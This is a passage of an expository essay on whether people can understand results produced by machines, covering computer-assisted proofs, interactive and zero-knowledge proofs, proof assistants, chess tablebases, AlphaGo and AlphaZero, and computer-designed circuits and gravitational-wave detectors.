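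These are good answers to the worry about whether the theorem is true. By 2005 Georges Gonthier had checked the whole proof, including the part done by computer, with a proof assistant, and there is little reason to doubt the theorem now. But someone who reads a proof usually also learns why the theorem holds, and a reliable check can't replace that understanding. The Martians could have had excellent evidence that Simon was always right and still lacked an explanation.

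### Two hundred terabytes

Appel and Haken at least designed the strategy of their proof. People contributed much less of the mathematics to a theorem that Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved by computer in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². The theorem is that you can colour each whole number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but you can't do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

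The first half is easy to check, because a computer can confirm in a second that a particular colouring works. The second half is about every possible colouring of 7,825 numbers, of which there are more than 10^2355. Heule and colleagues wrote the problem as a logical formula in which each number is a variable, true for red and false for blue. Each triple adds two conditions, that at least one member is red and that at least one is blue. Simplifying the formula left 3,745 variables. They then divided the problem into a million cases and used a SAT solver, a program that looks for ways to make a formula true, to show that none of the cases could work. This took about two days on 800 processor cores.

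The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading thirty characters a second nonstop would need around 200,000 years to finish it. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone with enough computing power can rebuild the proof. They call such proofs "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. Dean and Naibo point out that the solver is a general tool that doesn't use the formula's meaning, though Heule adjusted by hand how it divided the problem, which cut the estimated work from 300,000 processor hours to 35,000.

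In a separate project, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reconstructed the proof and checked all million cases with a formally verified program, using 2,608 days of processor time. This check establishes the theorem, provided the formula correctly expresses the original problem. People can check that part themselves, since the program Heule and colleagues used to write the formula is only 19 lines long.

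Heule and colleagues also found part of a reason why 7,825 is where the colouring fails. They fixed the colour of one number, 2,520, to avoid counting every colouring twice with the colours swapped. After that, 2,304 of the numbers turned out to have the same colour in every successful colouring up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are always red, while 625 and 7,800 are always blue. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

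so 7,825 can't be red and can't be blue. Anyone can follow this. The hard part is now to explain why those four numbers always have those colours, and for that there is still only the computation.

### Is there a shorter reason?

A long proof doesn't rule out a shorter one. Calude and Staiger give the example of Paolo Ruffini, who took about 500 pages to argue that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel later proved it in nine pages.

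A long search can also end in a short proof. The Robbins problem, from the 1930s, is whether three particular equations are enough to guarantee all the usual laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. According to Dean and Naibo, William McCune's program solved it in the 1990s after running for eight days and trying more than two and a half million times to rewrite an equation. The derivation it found was 13 lines long. A person could check it by hand, although 13 lines of symbols may not give much idea of why the answer is yes.

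Showing that a theorem has no short proof is extremely difficult. In 1998 Pudlak called doing so for the four-colour theorem in a reasonable system "a very distant goal". At the time, logicians could do it only for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak systems. Pudlak noted that even if someone managed it for ordinary set theory, one plausible new axiom might make the proof manageably short. For the triples theorem, Heule and colleagues ask whether a human-readable proof exists or their gigantic division into cases is the best possible. Dean and Naibo report that Heule and Kullmann later conjectured that the theorem is an "alien truth", which people can easily state but whose proofs are all too long for anyone to survey.

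If the conjecture is right, the machine understands nothing about the result that people don't. The list of cases is the best reason there is, even for a far more intelligent machine. The dog at the vet's is in a different position, because its appointment has a short explanation that it can't grasp. People also know exactly how the computer got the result, so it isn't magical in the middle sense. A mind that could hold all 200 terabytes at once might see a pattern in the cases, but it could presumably describe that pattern, and the description would be a shorter reason than the list.

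The worrying possibility, somewhere between these examples, is that a theorem might have a real explanation, full of ideas, that is a million pages long and cannot be shortened. No one could learn all of it, even though each page would be teachable. Large groups could divide up the work, as physicists do, but each person would still have to take most of it on trust.

### Arthur and Merlin

People can check some claims without reading a proof. In 1985 the computer scientist László Babai described a game between King Arthur, who has ordinary powers of reasoning and a coin to toss, and the wizard Merlin, who can calculate anything but may be lying. Merlin tries to convince Arthur of some claim. In a good game, Merlin can convince Arthur if the claim is true, but will almost certainly fail if it is false, whatever he tries. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a very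 similar idea, the interactive proof, at about the same time.

The best-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of numbered dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the dots of one turns it into the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, Merlin can simply show Arthur the renumbering. It is harder to prove that they aren't, since two graphs with only 20 dots each have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible renumberings to rule out. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for Merlin to do it. Call the graphs G and H. Each round goes like this:

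1. Arthur secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H.
2. He renumbers the dots of the chosen graph at random and shows Merlin the result.
3. Merlin says which of the two graphs it came from.
4. If Merlin is wrong, Arthur rejects the claim. If he is right, they play another round.

Suppose first that the graphs really are different. G is a path, with lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and H is a star, with lines 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. Arthur's coin picks the star, and after the renumbering its lines are 3–1, 3–4 and 3–2. Merlin sees that one dot has three lines, which no dot in the path has, so he correctly answers H. Arthur could have done this himself with graphs this small, but he may not be able to with large ones. Merlin can always compare the graph with G and with H, and exactly one will match.

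Now suppose Merlin is lying, and G and H are isomorphic. Then randomly renumbering G produces each possible graph with the same probability as randomly renumbering H. The graph Arthur shows Merlin therefore contains no information about the coin, so however intelligent Merlin is, he can only guess, and he is right with probability 1/2. His chance of surviving k rounds is (1/2)^k, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

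Arthur has to keep the coin hidden, whereas in Babai's original game Merlin sees every toss. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that anything Merlin can prove in a game with hidden tosses, he can also prove in a different game with visible ones.

By 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, had proved exactly which questions the method works for. By his theorem, usually written IP = PSPACE, Merlin can convince Arthur of the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe. "Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. One such question is who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

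The main trick is to turn the question into a sum. Suppose g is a polynomial in 100 variables, and Merlin claims that its values over all combinations of 0s and 1s add up to K. The sum has 2^100 terms, or about 10^30, so Arthur can't add it up. Instead he asks Merlin for the partial sum that leaves the first variable as an unknown x. This is a polynomial s(x), short enough to write down. Arthur checks that s(0) + s(1) = K. He then picks a random number r and asks Merlin to prove that s(r) is correct, which is a claim of the same kind with only 99 variables. After 100 rounds no variables are left, and Arthur calculates a single value of g himself.

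If K is wrong, Merlin has to send a false s(x) to pass the check. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points. If Arthur picks r at random from about a trillion numbers (using arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime, as hours do at twelve), the false polynomial will almost certainly be wrong at r, so Merlin will have another false claim to defend. Over the whole game, his chance of escaping detection is at most about 300 in a trillion.

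A computer could determine whether a statement has a proof of at most a million symbols in a given system by trying every string in turn, which would take an enormous amount of time but very little memory. By Shamir's theorem, a sufficiently powerful machine could therefore convince people that a particular theorem has *no* proof short enough to read in that system. A machine can't do the same for cognitive closure, because nobody knows how to state closure as a calculation.

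The phrase "sufficiently powerful" matters because Merlin can calculate anything and real machines can't. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, quoted by Buss, Gödel asked how fast the best possible machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. He thought it quite possible that the time grew only as fast as n or n². If so, a machine could replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Buss's argument against this, that mathematics seems inherently difficult for people and computers alike, is plausible but isn't a proof.

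### Convinced and none the wiser

An Arthur who follows the rules of the graph game learns nothing from it except that the graphs are different. Merlin only ever tells him the result of a coin toss that he already knew. Arthur could have written out the whole conversation on his own, and this is how computer scientists define a *zero-knowledge proof*: whatever Arthur sees, he could have produced without Merlin's help. (An Arthur who cheats might show Merlin some other graph that he wants to identify, so a full zero-knowledge version needs an extra step to prevent this.)

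Another example uses maps. Every map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Some maps need only three, but it can be very hard to tell which. Suppose Merlin has coloured a map with three colours and wants to convince Arthur without revealing the colouring. He swaps the three colours around at random and covers every country. Arthur picks a border at random, Merlin uncovers the countries on either side, and Arthur checks that their colours differ. Merlin then covers them, swaps the colours again, and they repeat the process. If the colouring is proper, Arthur sees only two different colours chosen at random each time, so he learns nothing about the rest of the map. If Merlin has no proper colouring, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, Arthur has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding such a border each round. After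 1,400 rounds, a cheating Merlin's chance of going undetected is at most (99/100)^1400, which is less than one in a million.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that this works for far more than maps. A computer can translate the claim "this theorem has a proof of at most n symbols" into a three-colouring problem, although not usually one on a flat map. So, if secure codes exist to replace the covers, a machine that had proved a theorem could make its users practically certain that the theorem is true without revealing anything about why. The result would be magical to them in the middle sense for as long as the machine did not reveal its proof.

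Arthur may not even need to examine much of a written proof. Pudlak mentions the PCP theorem, a 1992 result by Sanjeev Arora and others. Roughly, Merlin can rewrite any proof in a special form that lets Arthur detect a mistake with high probability by looking at a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. Pudlak adds that the theorem is about checking proofs and gives no new information about how long they have to be.

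### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematicians who want to check a machine's proof use programs called proof assistants. Most have a small central part, the *kernel*, which contains the rules of logic. The rest of the program, along with any AI connected to it, can suggest steps by any method, but only the kernel can accept a theorem. If the kernel has already accepted "A" and "if A then B", for instance, it will accept "B", but it won't do so merely because a very intelligent system is confident of "B". A bug or a lie outside the kernel can therefore waste time, but it shouldn't produce a false theorem.

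The kernel can be small because checking a step requires no ingenuity. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light is a few hundred lines long, so experts can read all of it. People do not necessarily read the proofs, though. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto mention that some automatic methods in the proof assistant Isabelle construct proofs that the program checks but does not normally display.

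Someone who relies on a proof assistant still has to trust three things:

- **The kernel.** It could contain a mistake, and so could the computer it runs on. People can reduce this risk by checking the same proof with a second kernel that somebody else wrote.
- **The axioms.** If they contradict each other, every statement has a proof, including the false ones. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A careless or dishonest author can also add an axiom, so users ask the assistant for a list of those a proof has used.
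- **The wording of the theorem.** The kernel checks the formal statement, and only people can judge whether it means what they think it means. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The formula (a − b) + b = a, which looks obviously true, is therefore false there when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left-hand side comes to 3.

The wording is probably the most common source of trouble. Benzmüller and colleagues cite Gödel's argument for the existence of God, which logicians have formalized in Isabelle. Anyone formalizing it must decide whether "everything" covers all possible beings or only those that exist in a given possible world. The ordinary text of the argument doesn't settle this, and some conclusions follow on only one reading.

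A theorem's wording is also the part that people are best placed to check, because it is usually far shorter than the proof. If an AI produced a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a mathematician relying on it would have to understand the statement and its definitions, but not the proof.

### Claims that no such method can check

People can therefore check what they don't understand, and they often grasp the idea of a proof long before they know whether the details work.

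All these methods need an exactly stated claim. A machine could prove that a bridge design meets a certain equation for stress, but not that the equation describes the steel the builders will use. If it recommends a new drug, Arthur has no theorem to test, and people have to test the drug on patients. A trial may show that the drug works without showing why, so here too people can check a result they don't understand, but they can't do it in twenty quick rounds, and some effects take decades to appear.

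Some exact claims can't be checked either. No method can check every true claim that some program will run forever. Even among questions that a computer could settle in principle, a single Merlin can convince Arthur only about those that need a reasonable amount of memory. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that two Merlins who can't talk to each other can convince him of a good deal more, much as detectives learn more by questioning suspects separately. This assumes, as nearly everyone does, that the class of problems two Merlins can handle is larger than the class one can.

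Claims about what people ought to do are even harder to check formally, because people can dispute whether any exact version is the right one. If a machine advises a government to change its pension system, economists can check the arithmetic, but no proof checker can check that the new system would be fairer. There is also no formal test for whether an explanation in ordinary language gives the machine's real reasons.

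## What have people learned from machines that already surpass them?

Machines have surpassed humans at some narrow tasks for decades, so people can already test the second premise of the three-step argument, that no human can explain what no human could have produced. Board games are the easiest place to test it because they have exact rules, undisputed results and careful records. People can run a similar test in engineering on a few devices that computers designed without a human plan.

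### Perfect play without reasons

When only a few pieces are left on a chessboard, a computer can list every position that could arise and work out the best move in each. ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* describes the method, which runs backwards from checkmate:

1. Find every position in which the defender is already checkmated.
2. Write 1 on every position in which the attacker can reach one of these in a single move.
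3. Write 2 on every position in which all the defender's legal moves lead to a 1.
4. Write 3 on every position in which the attacker can reach a 2, and carry on until no new position gets a number.

The finished list is a *tablebase*. To play perfectly, a program only has to look up the positions it can move to and pick the one with the lowest number if it is attacking, or the highest if it is defending. Ken Thompson, who built some of the first tablebases, joked that such a program plays "as well as god".

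The same method works on much simpler games. Suppose two players take turns to remove one, two or three matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player facing 1, 2 or 3 matches can win at once. A player facing 4 loses, because every move leaves 1, 2 or 3. A player facing 5, 6 or 7 can win by leaving 4, and a player facing 8 loses. After a few more rows of this table, most people notice that the losing piles are the multiples of four. They can also see why: whatever one player takes, the other can take enough to make four between them. Anyone who understands this no longer needs the table to play well.

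For many chess endings, nobody has found anything like the rule of four. The tablebase gives no reason for a move except a number that is lower than the numbers for the other moves. With rook and knight against two knights, the longest forced win takes 262 moves, and a grandmaster who plays through it understands most of the moves hardly better than a beginner does.

People have learned some things from tablebases. Chess players used to consider queen against rook a routine win. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat Thompson's program, which had the rook, within the fifty moves the rules allow. Browne could have won from the starting position in 31 moves, but he failed, partly because the program kept moving the rook away from its king, which the textbooks advised against. He studied the program's play, tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

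### Two bishops against a knight

In 1983 Thompson built a tablebase for the chess endgame of two bishops against a knight. Textbooks had taught since 1851 that the defender could often draw by putting the king and knight next to each other near a corner. The tablebase showed that the bishops win from almost every position, although it can take 66 moves.

Donald Michie had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker and became one of Britain's first AI researchers. He saw that this ending would make a good experiment, because no human had mastered it and the machine could provide every answer but not explain any of them. John Roycroft, a leading authority on chess endings who edited a magazine about them, agreed to be the pupil. He studied the tablebase's best lines for many months and played test positions against it.

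Roycroft divided the win into phases and could explain several of them, including how the bishops force the defender out of the fortress. In the long phase that follows, the defending king and knight roam the open board, and the attacker has to stop them from settling in another corner. The best moves in this phase looked aimless to him, and he never found principles for choosing a move. He did not reliably master the whole ending.

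Partial knowledge can still be useful against a human opponent. *A Database as a Second* recounts how grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman paused a game at the 1992 Linares tournament in a position that could lead to this ending. Timman prepared from published computer analysis and won. Speelman was not a perfect defender, so Timman could win without knowing everything Roycroft had been looking for.

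Roycroft's failure is evidence for the second premise, but it is hard to know how strong. There may be a helpful idea for the difficult phase that nobody has thought of. Or the list of positions may be the best reason anyone could give, as may be true of the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples. In that case the ending, like that proof, isn't magical in either the middle or the strong sense.

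### Machines that have to teach

Michie thought machines should be obliged to explain themselves. He wanted programs to stay within a "human window", the subject of a chapter in *The creative computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984). Roughly, a program is inside the window if a person could follow it without memorising too much or calculating too far. A tablebase requires too much memorising, and a program that searches millions of positions requires too much calculation.

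Michie saw expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, as a source of explanations as well as advice. A user who questioned the advice could see the chain of rules behind it. *Machine Intelligibility and the Duality Principle* (1996) likewise proposed that software that interacts with people should have a separate layer of explicit knowledge that users can query while the program runs.

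In 1988 Michie turned the demand into a standard, which Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, describe. A *weak* learning system gets better with more data. A *strong* one also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An *ultra-strong* one has to improve its users, and researchers can measure this as

benefit = (average score after studying the machine's explanation) − (average score after studying examples alone),

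where both scores are on new problems. This is a good test, because it doesn't count an explanation as successful merely because people liked it.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In the second game, AlphaGo astonished viewers with move 37. One of the English-language commentators thought it was a mistake, and Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

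AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The estimate came from a network that DeepMind had trained to predict the moves of strong human players, so it measured how far the move was from human habits, not how hard it was to understand. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him that game, was about as improbable by the same measure.

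The usual explanation of move 37 is fairly simple. Stones on the third line from the edge are good for securing territory along the side, while stones on the fourth line build influence towards the centre. AlphaGo played on the fifth line, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Teachers discouraged this because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side. But AlphaGo had stones elsewhere that the new one supported, and its strength in the centre turned out to be worth more than the territory it gave up. Professionals have since played similar moves.

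This explains why the move was good, but not what happened inside AlphaGo's networks. Anyone with a modern Go program can test the explanation by removing the supporting stones. If it is right, the same move should then be worse. A sceptic who suspects that people made up the explanation afterwards can check it this way.

People's first reactions to such moves are a poor guide to whether they will eventually understand them. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that Kasparov was so surprised by Deep Blue's play in the second game of their 1997 match that he accused IBM of cheating, and he maintained the accusation for nearly twenty years. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player, concluded in 2017 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, the version of AlphaGo that had beaten him was itself beaten, by 89 games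 to 11, by a successor that had learned only by playing against itself.

### How human players changed

Professional Go players seem to have learned from superhuman programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program called KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move KataGo would have chosen. The average quality of the professionals' moves was comparatively flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

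Players also became more adventurous. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that made the sequence differ from every earlier game in the records. This move had been coming later, as expected when the number of recorded games keeps growing, but after 2016 it jumped earlier. New moves also became much better. The table shows the researchers' estimates of move quality, with familiar moves before superhuman AI set to zero.

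| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AI, a professional who tried something new usually paid for it. Afterwards, the penalty almost disappeared.

Shin and colleagues found that players improved even where memorising the machine's moves would not have helped. The quality of human moves still rose after the researchers excluded the roughly 40 per cent that matched KataGo's first choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99 per cent of games are already unlike any earlier game by move 21. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent had departed from the program's recommended line, when a memorised sequence would no longer have applied.

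A comparison in *Computers and chess masters* makes it more likely that AI caused the change, which the timing alone can't prove. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new open-source programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The improvement in Go also began when a free program became available in early 2017, and younger players gained much more than older ones. A few famous games seem to have been less useful than a program that players could consult every day.

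Shin and colleagues' measure has a weakness because an AI program, KataGo, judged the quality of the moves. A player who merely learned to pick moves that KataGo rates highly would score better. This is probably a small problem, because in normal play KataGo is much stronger than any professional, so its ratings are closely tied to winning. It does have blind spots, and in 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it with a strategy designed to exploit one. A more serious limitation is that the data only measure how well people played. A player can develop a good feeling for a position without being able to explain it, and Shin and colleagues did not ask anyone for reasons.

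The change was also smaller than some people expected. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in the distribution of opening moves. This doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues, who studied the first sixty moves of each game, while Beheim concentrated on the very beginning. People had also been slowly moving towards the machine's style before there was a machine to copy. *Hybrid social learning* mentions that when researchers replayed three centuries of human games, a program like AlphaGo's successor chose the same move as the human more often in more recent games, with a steep rise from 2017.

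### Is the reason for move 37 out of reach?

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, argues that when a machine works on a much larger scale than a human observer, the reason for its actions becomes "physically inaccessible" to that person. The main example is Move 37.

The argument starts from Landauer's principle, a law of physics under which erasing one bit of information releases at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A brain has a limited supply of power, so in a given time it can only process changes up to some complexity B, measured as the length of the shortest program that would produce the change. To understand a move, a person has to break the reasoning into steps that each fall below B. If the machine's strategy can't be broken up this way, people can confirm that it wins but can only memorise the results.

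Li's formula makes it possible to calculate the limit. A brain uses about 20 watts and has a temperature of about 310 kelvin, so

B ≈ 20 / (1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

A Go position takes fewer than 600 bits to describe. AlphaGo's program, its weights and the position are together enough to produce its move, and they come to far less than a trillion bits, so the choice can't be more complex than that. The physical limit is billions of times larger, so it gives no reason to think that people can't understand move 37.

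Li could reply that everyone thinks far more slowly than physics allows. That is true, but it means the limit that matters is psychological, and only evidence about people can show where it lies. The evidence from Go is mostly against Li. Commentators broke move 37 into steps that amateurs can follow, and players improved in positions they could not have memorised.

The difficult phase of two bishops against a knight fits Li's description much better. People can confirm that every move wins, and nobody has found a chain of principles that leads to the moves. But the program that builds the tablebase is very short, so the moves aren't complex in Li's sense, and that kind of complexity doesn't explain why Roycroft found them hard.

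### Finding new ideas inside AlphaZero

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) fears that scientific theories by AI might become as opaque as the choices of chess engines. Even the strongest grandmasters can't always explain why an engine prefers one move to another. However, grandmasters normally study only an engine's moves and evaluations, while researchers can also look inside it.

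AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found many human chess concepts in the program's network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then searched for concepts that people did not have.

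AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of a position, settles on one line of play, and rejects others. For each position it considers, every unit in its network takes a numerical value. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these values, given by a list of weights, one for each unit. They looked for weights that gave the chosen line a higher weighted sum than the rejected lines at each step, while using as few units as possible.

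For example, suppose the network had only three units, with values (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 1, 3) in the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give totals of 5 and 1, so the second unit is enough to separate the lines, and whatever it responds to may be part of AlphaZero's reason for its choice. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 units, and they compared many steps and several rejected lines at once.

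This produced a great many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that disagreed with the final one in at least 80 per cent of the positions for a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it did from random positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
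- **Novelty.** They checked whether they could reconstruct the concept more accurately from the network's responses to AlphaZero's games than from its responses to human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Out of every thousand candidate concepts, 17 or 18 would survive. Schut and colleagues then tested some of these on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The solutions consisted only of moves, and nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were.

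| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first attacked with it from g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. Although the detour looks like a waste of time, it weakens Black's king. In one continuation, this lets White come out ahead after giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a terrible trade. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing. A club player can understand this once somebody has pointed it out.

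The concept that supposedly links this puzzle to others is harder to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe it as something like using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages, but admit that this may not capture the whole idea. The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "not natural", and one, even after seeing the solution, said the idea was hard to spot.

Four people are a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions, so the champions may have learned only to look for strange moves. The player who started with no correct answers could not have done worse the second time. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the chance of eight or more rises among the ten changes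 would have been about one in eighteen.

The filter also limits what we can learn from the study about step 2. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". But the study tested only concepts that a weaker program could learn from a few examples. Many of the rejected concepts probably applied to a single position or were already common knowledge, but the filter might well also have removed any that no human could learn. The study is good evidence that people can learn some things that only a machine had discovered, but it doesn't show what proportion of them people could learn.

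### Explanations that did not help

The grandmasters learned from examples without explanations. Ai and colleagues instead gave ordinary people explanations written by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These explanations were meant to teach them how to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault.

The strategy is to choose a test that splits the possibilities as evenly as possible. Suppose any one of eight gates in an electrical circuit might be faulty. A test that splits them into four and four always leaves four suspects. A test that separates one from the other seven might find the fault immediately, but on average it leaves (1 × 1 + 7 × 7) / 8 = 6.25 suspects. The same strategy helps find a blockage in water pipes or a number in an ordered list.

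A program learned the strategy from circuits, and language models turned what it had learned into plain English. Ai and colleagues compared 62 people who read these explanations with 40 who read none and 42 who read short explanations by human experts. All three groups also had practice problems with feedback. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits, pipes or lists.

Among the 56 people who did well on their first problem, those who had the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than the others, while the machine-written explanations were no better than no explanation. Ai and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. They think the experts' explanations helped because they were brief and stuck to the main rule. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated the longer machine-written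 explanations above the hand-made templates of earlier studies. Those studies had taught people, among other things, a winning strategy for a simple game.

Halving a list of suspects is an easy idea, so this failure came from the machine's poor teaching rather than the limits of the human mind. The explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind the models of late 2026, so the result may not hold for newer ones. But it shows that users might find a machine's results baffling only because of how it explains them.

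### A circuit that depended on disconnected parts

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex, had a computer design a circuit by artificial evolution. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, using only 100 cells in a corner of a chip that a computer can rewire. The computer started with 50 random designs, tested each on the real chip, and kept and recombined the better ones with small random changes. After several thousand generations, this produced a circuit that did the job almost perfectly without a clock, which a human engineer would have wanted for timing the signals.

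When Thompson examined the winning design, he found that most of the cells made no difference. A few of the others had no connection through which they could have affected the output, but the circuit worked less well when he fixed them at a constant value. They must have been influencing their neighbours in some way that the wiring diagram didn't show, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also worked less well on a different part of the chip, or outside the temperature range in which it had evolved.

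Thompson and Paul Layzell published a longer analysis in 1999, after probing the chip, simulating the circuit and building a version from separate components. They identified the feedback loops that mattered and narrowed down when the circuit distinguished the tones. The slower tone consists of pulses lasting 500 millionths of a second, and the faster one of pulses lasting 50. The circuit responded according to a pulse's length within about 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended. It remained unexplained how the circuit did this, because they could not detect any activity during the pulse that might have kept track of the time.

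The circuit was therefore magical in the middle sense, and partly still is, although no great intelligence designed it. Evolution selected whatever worked, including accidental properties of one piece of silicon that engineers normally try to suppress. The missing explanation probably involves ordinary physics, in details that nobody has managed to measure and few people would spend years trying to find. Nobody thinks it is too deep for humans to understand.

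### Detectors that nobody would have drawn

Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a computer to design gravitational-wave detectors, and described the results in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025). Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as colliding black holes. The LIGO observatories in the United States detect them by sending laser light down two long arms and comparing the beams when they return.

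Krenn, Drori and Adhikari started with a large simulated grid of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts. Their program could adjust every property of every part, and could in effect remove a mirror by making it perfectly transparent. It searched for the settings that made the detector most sensitive. They published fifty designs that outperform, in simulation, the best human plans for the next generation of detectors. For some signals, a detector could cover up to fifty times the volume of space, which means detecting events up to 3.7 times as far away, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

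Adhikari told *Quanta Magazine* in 2025 that the program's first designs had looked like an incomprehensible mess, with no symmetry or beauty. The physicists took months to understand one of its tricks, which was to add a three-kilometre ring where light circulated before reaching the detector. The ring reduces quantum noise through a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

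The three physicists analysed some of the designs and released all of them so that others could study the rest. They have not explained all fifty, but they are in a much better position than Thompson was, because the program worked entirely with equations that physicists already knew. They can remove a mirror from the simulation, see whether the sensitivity drops, and repeat this until only the essential parts are left. Thompson could also disable a cell, but his diagram didn't show the effects that mattered.

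### What made some results teachable

The results that people came to understand were mostly new combinations of familiar ideas. Go players already knew about influence in the centre, chess players knew that a pawn on h6 can weaken a king, and the theory behind the ring had been in the physics literature for decades. Experts had to change their minds about when an idea applies or how much it is worth, which can be difficult, but they did not need an entirely new kind of concept.

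Being able to question the machine repeatedly also helped. Go players with a program at home could try a move of their own and immediately see how much it weakened their position. Repeated questioning was not enough for Roycroft, who could ask the tablebase about any position. Its answers were accurate, but he could not condense them into anything shorter than the table itself.

How much people learned also depended on who they were. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they expected that only people at the limit of human knowledge would be ready for the next step. In the fault-finding study, explanations seemed to help only those who had started well. "Humanity with all its tools" may therefore understand a result that still baffles nearly everyone who uses it.

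The second premise is false as a general claim, since people have explained several results that no human had produced. The weaker claim that some such results will remain unexplained for a very long time is harder to dismiss. But the results here that have been hardest to explain came from a lookup table and from blind trial and error, neither of which is intelligent in any ordinary sense, while AlphaGo and AlphaZero produced ideas that professionals could use. The examples are few, and Schut and colleagues selected theirs for being teachable, but together they give little support to the idea that results become harder to explain as machines become more intelligent.

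None of the game-playing machines could explain its own results. AlphaGo could not tell Lee Sedol about influence in the centre, for example, so people had to work that out for themselves. A generally superhuman machine could presumably explain its results, but it might use concepts much further from ours than anything in Go or chess.

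## How much of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis do people understand?

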